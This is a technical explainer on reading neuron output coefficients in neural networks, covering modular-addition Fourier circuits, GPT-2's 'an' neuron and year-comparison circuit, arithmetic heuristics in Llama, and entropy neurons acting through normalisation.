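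Deleting a neuron leaves a gap where its rectangle was, because the weights fix the widths of the neighbouring rectangles. Deleting many neurons by coefficient size is worse than deleting them evenly across phases, because neurons with small coefficients for a given answer have similar phases. Suppose we rank a large, evenly spread group by coefficient for answer c and delete the lower half. On inputs whose correct answer is c, the remaining neurons still produce 84% of the original wave. On inputs whose answer lies a quarter of a turn away on this frequency's circle, they produce only 16%. At an eighth of a turn, the wave keeps 58% of its height but peaks about 30 degrees from the correct answer. Testing only on inputs whose answer is c would miss this damage, because the deleted neurons are nearly irrelevant to c but essential to other answers.

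The calculation needs far fewer neurons than the 116 in the group. Nine neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases would approximate the integral with an error of at most about 5% of its average size. Nine well-chosen neurons from the group might therefore replace the whole group if their output weights were scaled up. They would have to be chosen by phase, which a ranking by size ignores, so the network could have much more circuit sparsity than any such ranking would find.

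### Error bounds

Yip and colleagues measured how far the sum of rectangles is from the integral in the trained network. Over all inputs, the error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

They also wanted a guarantee that did not require trying every input, since an explanation that must be checked on every input simplifies nothing. The curve under which the rectangles lie is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase it can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these differences over all the rectangles, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives a bound that holds for every input. The time to compute this bound grows with the number of neurons, not the number of pairs.

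The resulting bounds were between 48% and 70%. They are informative, because a 100% bound would be no better than guessing that the integral is zero, but they are more than ten times the real error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to cancellation. Where rectangles overlap in one region and leave space in the next, the two errors partly offset each other, and the bound cannot efficiently account for this.

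The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. In those 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The phases were roughly even, by the paper's criterion, in only 54 of the 100 networks.

### Disagreements about the algorithm

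In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can solve this task in more than one way. In the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, the network multiplies the coordinates of a and b, and the logits depend only on cos(ω(a + b − c)). In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points first, and the logits have the extra factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| from the derivation above. This factor is a weakness because when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and the wave almost disappears.

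Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with ordinary attention behaved like the clock algorithm and one with constant attention like the pizza algorithm. When they restricted the constant-attention model to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Small changes in settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks appeared to run several versions in parallel.

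Yip and colleagues got the opposite result for the complete logits of their own constant-attention model, where the clock formula had an R² of 0.98 and the pizza formula 0.86. They traced this to a small second component, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. It adds to the correct answer's logit where the pizza wave is weakest, so the total resembles a clock. Restricting the model to one circle probably removes this component, which would explain why the two papers disagree. A summary that kept only each neuron's largest frequency would also miss it.

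McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard clock and pizza as two versions of one procedure. On their account, each neuron responds to a set of sums that lie close together on its frequency's circle, and the network finds the answer where the sets for different frequencies overlap. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In multilayer perceptrons with up to four layers, they replaced the neurons with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy over a wide range of training settings. This result supports the wave description more directly than the comparison with the theorem, since other procedures could also use waves.

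The dispute between clock and pizza matters less for output coefficients than for activations. The two algorithms produce the activations differently, but both end by multiplying waves in a + b by cos(ωc) and sin(ωc). The table of coefficients could be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which algorithm a network uses.

McCracken and colleagues also do not establish how many neurons each frequency needs. One of their groups had only 14 neurons. When they multiplied every weight of a group's neurons by random factors, typically within about 25% of 1, the loss stayed stable, so the network does not depend on the exact size of any coefficient. In the same network, deleting two groups of four unusual neurons, which mixed several frequencies, had little effect on accuracy.

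### How few is "few"?

The number of frequencies varies between networks. Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks with the same design, and each used three or four frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that the number grows only logarithmically with the modulus in networks that learn their own embeddings or have more than one hidden layer. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding tend to use every available frequency. In one such network, trained with modulus 23, He and colleagues found all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's row was sparse because it contained a single frequency, but the matrix as a whole was not sparse.

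The number of frequencies a network needs also depends on the training method. For addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counted how many a network needed to recover 95% of its test accuracy. The average was 6.7 with the usual training method and 9.3 with an alternative learning rule. The paper describes both as a small set, though 9.3 is 62% of the 15 available.

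Similar waves appear in different architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found them in a network that reads its input one step at a time, where each successive pair of patterns in the unembedding matrix had its own frequency. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model that generates an image of the answer contained the same products of sines and cosines. Cosine curves fitted the weights of He and colleagues' ReLU network almost perfectly, but Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, reports a "qualitatively different weight structure" in ReLU networks trained on modular addition.

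### Sparse in which basis?

The coefficients of Nanda and colleagues' network are dense when listed by answer and sparse when listed by frequency, though both lists contain the same information. The two lists use different bases, where a basis is a set of patterns that can be combined to build any list of a given length. Whether the matrix is sparse therefore depends on the basis, and a histogram of raw coefficients tests sparsity only in the answer basis.

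Multiplication modulo 113 shows how easy it is to choose the wrong basis. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication and measured its embedding in two ways. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding was spread almost evenly across frequencies (Gini index 0.07), and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency.

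Nguyen then reordered the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For instance, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. Reordering did not change the network, but the Gini index rose to 0.58, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had a single frequency. The network had learned to multiply by adding exponents, and this was hard to see in the usual order. About 80% of networks trained from other random starting points used the same mechanism.

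The freedom to choose a basis also makes it easy to find sparsity that means little. For any matrix, even a random one, the singular value decomposition finds a pair of bases in which all the off-diagonal entries are zero. A claim of sparsity is more convincing if the basis comes from the task rather than the matrix. Waves are a natural choice for addition modulo 113, because adding a fixed number to every answer shifts a wave without changing its frequency. The ablations of Nanda and colleagues provide further support by showing that the network's performance depends on the five frequencies and not on the other 51.

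The structure of the task does not suggest a similar basis for a language model's vocabulary. Virtual weights that look dense token by token might still be sparse in some other description, but researchers have to find that description without a known structure, such as an addition table, to guide them.

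## GPT-2: one neuron for the word "an", many neurons for comparing years

Researchers studying pretrained language models have no known structure like that of modular addition to guide them, so they mostly read coefficients one token at a time. In GPT-2, this works well for the choice between "a" and "an", where one neuron stands out, but badly for naming a year later than a given year, which depends on many neurons.

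### The neuron for "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, but GPT-2 has to output the article before that word. In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. The model has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, with 5,120 neurons in each MLP.

They first needed a prompt that GPT-2 would continue with "an", and could not find one for GPT-2 Small. For GPT-2 Large, they used a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

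To find out which parts of the model mattered, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They ran the model on the lemon prompt, replaced one layer's output with its value from the apple prompt, and measured how far the logit difference between "an" and "a" moved towards its apple value:

recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) / (apple difference − lemon difference).

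If the difference were 1 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt, a patch that raised it from −1 to 0 would recover 50%. MLP layers 0 and 31 (counting from zero) stood out, though layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does. Patching all of MLP 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Miller and Neo then patched its neurons one at a time, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50%.

For this pair of prompts, the other 5,119 neurons in the layer therefore add almost nothing as a group, although some could have large effects that cancel out. The patched activation passed through four later layers, so the 50% is the neuron's total effect. Those later layers may explain why MLP 31 recovers only half of the difference even though the logit lens shows a sharp jump towards "an" right after that layer on the apple prompt. On the lemon prompt, a later MLP may keep adding to the logit of "a" regardless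 of layer 31's output.

Patching alone doesn't show whether the neuron raises the logit for "an", lowers the logit for "a", or writes something that a later layer converts into either effect. The output coefficients show that at least part of its effect is to promote "an" directly. Neuron 892's coefficient for "an" is much larger than its coefficients for unrelated tokens such as "any" and "had", and much larger than any other neuron's coefficient for "an". A few other neurons also have fairly large coefficients for "an".

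Readers of the post questioned the comparison between neurons, because the scale of an output vector is partly arbitrary. One commenter replied that training limits this freedom if it includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Let A be the length of a neuron's input vector and B the length of its output vector. Multiplying the first by s and dividing the second by s changes the neuron's share of the penalty to

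s²A² + B²/s²,

which is smallest when the two rescaled vectors have equal length. Weight decay thus pushes each neuron towards one particular scale. It does not make different neurons fire equally strongly, so a large coefficient still needs support from patching or some other measure of effect, which neuron 892 has.

### How often its firing predicts "an"

The apple and lemon prompts show that the neuron matters for one sentence. For a broader test, Miller and Neo ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model, grouped the positions by the neuron's activation, and calculated how often "an" was the model's top prediction in each group. This share rose noisily with activation until "an" was always the top prediction. They report this trend rather than a single hit rate, which would depend on the chosen activation threshold.

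The word "an" occurred about 12,000 times in this text, but GPT-2 Large made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times. The trend shows how likely the model is to predict "an" when the neuron fires strongly, but not how many of these predictions came without strong firing. Miller and Neo think that the other neurons with fairly large coefficients may account for some of those.

They then tried to find similar neurons from the weights alone. Their first search took the strongest neuron for each token and kept those with the largest lead over the second-strongest. It found neuron 1921 in layer 28, for "though", but this neuron's firing was a poor match for the model's predictions of "though". The neuron also has a high coefficient for "however", so the test counted a miss whenever it fired and the model predicted "however".

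A stricter search kept only pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match, and scored each pair by multiplying its two margins over the runners-up. The top pair was the token "i" and neuron 4142 in layer 33. For each of the top five pairs, the model predicted the token more often when the neuron fired more strongly. These are the most extreme pairs in the model, so they are weak evidence about ordinary neurons. Miller and Neo add that a good match could still fail to predict behaviour, for instance if several weaker neurons or an attention head promoted the token instead, or if later layers cancelled the neuron's effect.

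Even a perfect match doesn't show what makes the neuron fire. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied this for "next-token neurons", their term for neurons with a large coefficient for some token. In GPT-2 Large, the strongest neuron for a token tends to be in a late layer, so they took the top 40 neurons from each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they looked for attention heads whose output aligned with its input weights. One head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" but not after "such". The neuron for "number" responds to one head in phrases about rankings, such as "number one", and to another in phrases such as "passport number".

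Many heads were harder to describe. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each head and then used it to predict when the head would be active on new prompts, scoring 0.575 on average, where guessing gives 0.5. So it is much easier to identify which token one of these neurons promotes than the contexts in which it does so.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

GPT-2 has many neurons like neuron 892. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. In one GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons were what they call universal, meaning that they had close counterparts in the other models that fired on the same inputs. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers fell into three types, which can be recognised by how a neuron's coefficients are distributed across the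 vocabulary.

| Type | Direct effect | Sign in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a coherent set of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression | Lowers a coherent set of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition | Raises one large group and lowers the rest | High variance |

One prediction neuron raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't.

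An artificial example shows why the types need different statistics. Suppose a neuron's coefficients for 50,000 tokens are Gaussian noise, except that 300 tokens for years lie ten standard deviations higher. The kurtosis is then about 26, compared with 3 for pure noise, and the skew is about +2.9. If the 300 tokens lay ten standard deviations lower, the skew would be about −2.9 and the kurtosis would not change. Suppose instead that half of the noise coefficients shift up by one standard deviation and the other half shift down by one. The variance doubles, but the kurtosis falls to 2.5, below that of noise, so a search for high kurtosis would miss the neuron.

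Prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, but in the last few layers suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five GPT-2 Medium models and a similar one in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia results suggest that the pattern isn't just an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, since Pythia uses separate matrices.

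Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years is thus most active just before a year, so if we looked only at when it fires, we might conclude that it promotes years. The sign of its coefficients shows that it suppresses them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens combine into a more reliable estimate. If so, a single neuron's coefficient describes one of many contributions, and adding up the positive coefficients alone would overstate how strongly the model predicts a year.

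A clear pattern of coefficients does not necessarily mean a large effect on the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that ablating universal neurons significantly increased prediction error. Those in the first layer, where output coefficients are least informative, had a disproportionate effect on the output.

### Newer models

In Llama and other models with gated neurons, the sign of a neuron's coefficients is arbitrary, and so is the sign of their skew, so the labels "prediction" and "suppression" do not transfer directly. High kurtosis still identifies neurons that act on a small set of tokens, but researchers need the activations to tell whether a neuron raises or lowers those tokens' logits.

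Gerstner and Schütze avoid the problem by using the cosine between a neuron's ungated input vector and its output vector, which stays the same when both change sign. A neuron with a positive cosine tends to strengthen the direction it detects in the residual stream, and one with a negative cosine tends to weaken it. In all 12 models they examined, including four Llama models, the median cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. This fits the late rise of suppression neurons in GPT-2. The "an" neuron strengthens the direction it detects. In a comment on their post, Miller and Neo report that its input weights also align with "an", so it partly amplifies a signal already in the residual stream.

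Vocabulary alignment appears in Llama models too, but few neurons are as simple as neuron 892. Avrahamy and colleagues split the weight vectors of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into parts with a clearer meaning. They search for a vector that is close to the neuron's own but has a higher kurtosis across the vocabulary, then mask the tokens that stand out and search again, up to 50 times. Together, the parts point in nearly the same direction as the original vector (cosine above 0.95).

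To test the parts of output vectors, the researchers fed each vector into the model and had the model describe it in words. Removing one part made that part's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the description, while removing a different part made them somewhat more frequent. Since a neuron multiplies its whole output vector by a single activation, it promotes the tokens of every part each time it fires. A large coefficient may therefore be a side effect of a neuron that fires for another reason.

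A simpler method, reading off the top tokens, masking them and reading off the next ones, did no better than chance on Gemma-2. That test used input weights and measured whether the tokens indicated which texts activate a neuron. The result is a reason not to use the top tokens of an output vector to guess when a neuron fires, though it doesn't show that those tokens are wrong.

Some recent models run the same layers several times before producing an output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in such models and found most of them in the final layers, which run only once. Ouro is an exception, with such neurons in its repeated layers. Their coefficients are the same on every pass, so any difference in their effects between passes must come from their activations and from the layers that follow.

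### Comparing years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits years like these into two tokens, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They mainly measured the total probability of years after the start year minus that of the remaining years. By this measure, GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts.

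A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on this measure without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year, by taking the probability of the year just after it and subtracting the probability of the year just before it. GPT-2 averaged 6.0%, while a model that always answered 99 would score zero for every start year except 98.

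They used path patching to locate the computation. This method changes a component's input, here to the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, but lets the change travel along only one route through the model. Changing the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits reduced performance by 56%, and changing its route through MLP 11, the last layer, reduced it by 16%. For MLP 8, the reductions were 14% for the direct route and 39% for the indirect one. Because coefficients measure only direct effects, they are a reasonable tool for MLP 10 but would miss most of what MLP 8 does.

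Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct route of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and ranked the neurons by the change in performance. Leaving normalisation aside, patching neuron i changes the logit of year y by

(aᵢ(01) − aᵢ(YY)) cᵢ(y),

where YY is the original start year and cᵢ(y) is the neuron's coefficient for y. A neuron with large coefficients has no effect in this test if it fires equally strongly for both start years. Most neurons had almost no effect, so the finding of sparsity concerns changes in contributions, and a list of coefficients could look quite different.

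For each leading neuron, they multiplied the output vector by the unembedding matrix and then by the neuron's activation for each start year. This gives a table with a row for every start year and a column for every possible answer. Every row contains the same coefficients, scaled by the activation for that start year. Scaling changes the size of the coefficients but not the answer year at which they rise. Since the correct cutoff changes with the start year, no single neuron can compute greater-than.

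The fourth most important neuron always favours later years. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for other start years. The tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century. Its coefficient for the difference between two years would be small, but it still affects the performance measure because it lowers years relative to all other tokens.

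We can calculate how well a few neurons could do in principle from an ideal table with a 1 wherever the answer is later than the start year and a 0 elsewhere. We first subtract each row's average, since a constant shift doesn't affect the choice between years. With start years from 02 to 98, the best single neuron accounts for 61% of the resulting table's sum of squares. Its coefficients rise smoothly from the earliest year to the latest, so it favours late years whatever the start year, much like the fourth neuron above. The best ten neurons would reach 94%, but they would spread the cutoff over about ten years. Reproducing the table exactly takes 97 neurons.

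Hanna and colleagues found that the 10 neurons with the largest contributions together produced an imperfect version of greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the logits rose consistently between the start year and the year after it. Ten neurons are about 0.3% of the layer and 200 are about 6.5%, so how many neurons matter depends on whether we want to explain the general trend or the cutoff itself.

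These read-outs ignore the final normalisation. To check whether this matters, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct routes from the leading neurons to the logits and compared the model's actual logits before and after. For the top three neurons, the changes had essentially the same patterns as the read-outs and differed only in magnitude. The same was true for the top ten, whether their separate effects were summed or all ten were patched together. We would expect this if patching a few neurons barely changes the normalisation's divisor. The check would fail for entropy neurons, which work mainly by changing that divisor.

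The same parts of the model respond to prompts about a range of prices, where a larger number is again correct. But they also respond to "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", and GPT-2 then wrongly names a later year. The coefficients are identical in both cases, so they could not have shown that the model uses the mechanism where it shouldn't.

### Arithmetic as many simple rules

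Larger models also seem to add and subtract by combining many neurons with fixed outputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To rank neurons, they replaced each one's activation with its activation on a prompt with a different answer, then measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. This ranking uses total effects, because later layers could respond to the replacement.

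In Llama3-8B, the 200 highest-ranked neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high performance. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by keeping those neurons in the 16 middle and late layers that produce the answer and replacing the others in these layers with their averages over all arithmetic prompts. They also averaged the attention heads outside a small selected set. The 200 neurons per layer still add up to 3,200 for each of the four operations. For any two operations, on average only 54% of the neurons in their combined sets belong to both.

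The measure of performance is lenient. It divides the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescales the result so that the model scores 0 with everything averaged and 1 when intact. If a wrong answer had a logit of 20 and the correct one 19, the ratio would be 0.95, and the score could be close to 1 even though the model would answer incorrectly. The discarded neurons also keep their average activations, so they may still contribute a general preference for numbers.

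Each important neuron tends to apply a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 fires when a sum is between about 240 and 270, and its largest coefficients are for 254, 255 and 253, so its coefficients are a good guide to its function. But neuron 10226 in layer 16 fires when the first number is small, and its largest coefficients include those for 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to the answer. Neurons like this often prepare information for later layers, and ranking them by their coefficients for the answer would be a mistake.

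An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of the prompts covered by the rule were among those on which the neuron was strongest. For rules about the answer, strength was the neuron's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by its coefficient for the correct answer. The candidate rules included many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so some matches may be coincidences.

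Ablations give better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The effect on other prompts was usually smaller. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several rules support each answer. When they instead removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt, accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number from rules that did not apply.

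Llama3-8B's errors show why counting neurons is not enough. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit.

Some of these rules resemble the waves in networks that add modulo 113. For example, a neuron that fires whenever a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 fires at every fifth number. Other researchers had found wave-like features in language models fine-tuned on addition, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these as part of a broader collection of rules. Avrahamy and colleagues later found that a Llama neuron's output vector usually mixes several groups of tokens, so a neuron that applies one rule to arithmetic may also promote unrelated words. A test restricted to arithmetic prompts would not detect this.

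### Why the coefficient goes further for "an"

The choice between "an" and "a" depends on one number, the logit difference. A single neuron can supply that number on every input by firing more or less strongly. Its coefficient shows whether firing raises or lowers the difference, but not when the neuron fires. Neuron 892 fires when "an" is the right word. One could not have assumed this from the weights, because suppression neurons fire before tokens whose logits they lower.

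A neuron's output coefficients explain little about how GPT-2 compares years unless we also know when the neuron fires. Suppose we rank the neurons of MLP 10 by their coefficient for 33 minus their coefficient for 32, to explain the cutoff after 1732. The top neurons would raise 33 relative to 32 whenever they fire, but some might fire only for start years after 50, as the third most important neuron mostly does. Both 32 and 33 are wrong answers for those start years, so raising one relative to the other doesn't help. The neurons that do fire for 1732 may each add only a small part of the step from 32 to 33. To find them, we need each neuron's activation for that start year, and to see the cutoff we have to add up their contributions.

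## Neurons whose direct effect differs from their total effect

Deleting a neuron changes the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and it changes the input to every later layer. The neuron's direct contribution to a logit includes neither change. Hanna and colleagues found that the change in normalisation made little difference when they checked the leading neurons for comparing years in GPT-2 Small. For a few other neurons in that model, it accounts for most of the effect of deletion.

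### Entropy neurons

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer whose activations had an unusually large influence on the entropy of the output, and named them entropy neurons. Their output coefficients, once centred, are close to zero for every token, so ranking neurons by coefficient size would put them at the bottom.

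Stolfo and colleagues looked for such neurons using two numbers. One is the length of the neuron's output vector w. The other is

LogitVar(w) = the variance, over all tokens t, of (w · uₜ) / (‖w‖ ‖uₜ‖).

The fraction is the cosine between the output vector and a token's unembedding vector. If it is nearly the same for all tokens, the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the softmax output. Some neurons in GPT-2 Small had a very low LogitVar but long output vectors. This is odd because weight decay should have shrunk these vectors unless they were useful.

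To find out how entropy neurons were useful, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once letting the LayerNorm divisor change and once holding it fixed. They did this for six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution also holds the divisor fixed, so it was a good approximation for typical neurons but missed much of the effect of these six.

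Stolfo and colleagues don't count the part of the effect that goes through the divisor as direct, but others do, because it passes through no later layer. Under the second definition, an entropy neuron has a large direct effect that its coefficients don't reflect.

### Directions the unembedding almost ignores

In GPT-2 Small, a long vector in the residual stream can leave all 50,257 logits almost unchanged. The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix helps explain why. It gives 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how far the logits move when the stream moves one unit in that direction. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755. This leaves about a dozen directions, called a near-null space, in which the stream can move a long way with hardly any direct change to the logits.

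All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this space. For each neuron in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues calculated ρ, the length of its output vector's projection onto the bottom 12 directions divided by the vector's full length. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768) ≈ 0.13. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the effects that depended most on the divisor.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, may encourage such a space to form. It favors storing information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. The singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, especially the smallest ten or so.

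### How a zero coefficient can change the probabilities

Suppose the residual stream has four entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. Their logits are five times the first, second and third entries after RMSNorm, respectively, and the fourth entry affects no logit directly. A neuron with output vector (0, 0, 0, 1) has an activation of 12.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
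|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (6, 4, 2, 0) | (6, 4, 2, 12) |
| Divisor (root mean square) | 3.74 | 7.07 |
| Logits of A, B and C | 8.0, 5.3, 2.7 | 4.2, 2.8, 1.4 |
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 93.1%, 6.4%, 0.4% | 76.8%, 18.7%, 4.5% |

The neuron's coefficient is zero for every token and for every logit difference, so its contribution is also zero. But deleting it would raise the probability of A from 76.8% to 93.1%. The order of the tokens would stay the same, because dividing all the logits by a positive number does not change their order. A test that only counted correct answers would fail to detect this neuron too.

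The same neuron could also make the model more confident. If other components had already set the fourth entry to −12, an activation of 12 would bring it back to zero and shrink the divisor. A similar effect may explain why limiting two of the six entropy neurons slightly increased entropy in one experiment.

### What entropy neurons do in real models

The strongest effect in that experiment came from neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. Models become very confident on the second pass because they can copy from the first. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average, the entropy on the second pass fell by up to 70%. On naturally occurring repeats of six tokens, it fell by up to 20%.

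On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. Its activation depends partly on attention heads that detect repeated text. Switching off one of these heads lowered the neuron's average activation on repeated text from about 9 to about 4. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the context.

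Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in two GPT-2 models, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Fixing the divisor removed about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

A search based on weights alone can't establish the mechanism. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selects the ten with the lowest LogitVar. This procedure would return ten neurons from any model. It found largely the same neurons before and after post-training, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that they cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. But neurons with the same weights could still fire differently. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines learned directions in the near-null space instead of neurons. Ablating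 some of them shifted the entropy much more than ablating random ones, but ablating others had a negligible effect, so writing to the near-null space doesn't guarantee an influence on the output.

Confidence can also depend on coefficients that are easy to see. Stolfo and colleagues describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

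### GPT-2 without normalisation

A more drastic way to test the role of normalisation is to remove it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in each normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant, one step at a time, while fine-tuning the model. For GPT-2 Small, this took 300 training steps. The resulting model had a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.10 for the original and 3.01 for a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

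They then measured how accurate direct logit attribution is for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attributed contribution. The average error was 49% of the average size of the measured effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. It was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero in the model without normalisation, where the divisor is constant and the two calculations are algebraically identical.

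A formula that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive shows how the error can be so large. Let S be the divisor before a component is removed and S′ the divisor afterwards. If the logit would change by Δ with the divisor fixed, the actual change is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ.

Suppose the logit is 15, the component contributes 0.3, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.01. The logit then changes by 0.15 − 0.303 ≈ −0.15, about half the −0.3 that direct logit attribution predicts. A 1% change in the divisor matters this much because it rescales the whole logit, not just the component's share. For a logit difference of 2 instead, the change would be 0.02 − 0.303 ≈ −0.28, close to the prediction. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so the error for logit differences may well be smaller.

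Baroni and colleagues measured the 49% figure for attention heads and did not repeat the measurement for neurons. Applying it to a typical neuron would be a mistake, because Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference for 100 random neurons. But many neurons together can change the divisor substantially, so an experiment that removes all but the top few neurons should recompute the divisor.

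Baroni and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 Medium with a version without normalisation, and identified the same three entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, in both. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages increased the original model's loss but did not affect the version without normalisation, as expected if the neurons act only through the divisor. The version without normalisation was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons' lack of effect is only part of the reason.

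### Neurons that act through later layers

Most neurons are not in the last layer, so they can also affect the output through later neurons, even if their own coefficients are zero. Suppose an early neuron writes to a direction that has no direct effect on any logit. A ReLU neuron in a later layer has an input weight of 2 for that direction, a bias of −1 and a coefficient of 3 for token A minus token B. If the early neuron's activation is 1, the later neuron's activation is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, which adds 3 to the logit difference. Without the early neuron, the later one receives −1 and outputs zero. The early neuron therefore has a total effect of 3, although its direct contribution is zero.

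Once the later neuron is active, each additional unit of the early neuron's activation raises the logit difference by 2 × 3 = 6, the product of the weights along this path. When the early neuron's activation is below 0.5, it has no effect. Even with a complete list of virtual weights, calculating the early neuron's effect would therefore require the activations of the neurons in between.

Measurements on whole layers suggest that direct and total effects often differ. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) ablated each layer of a 32-layer Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

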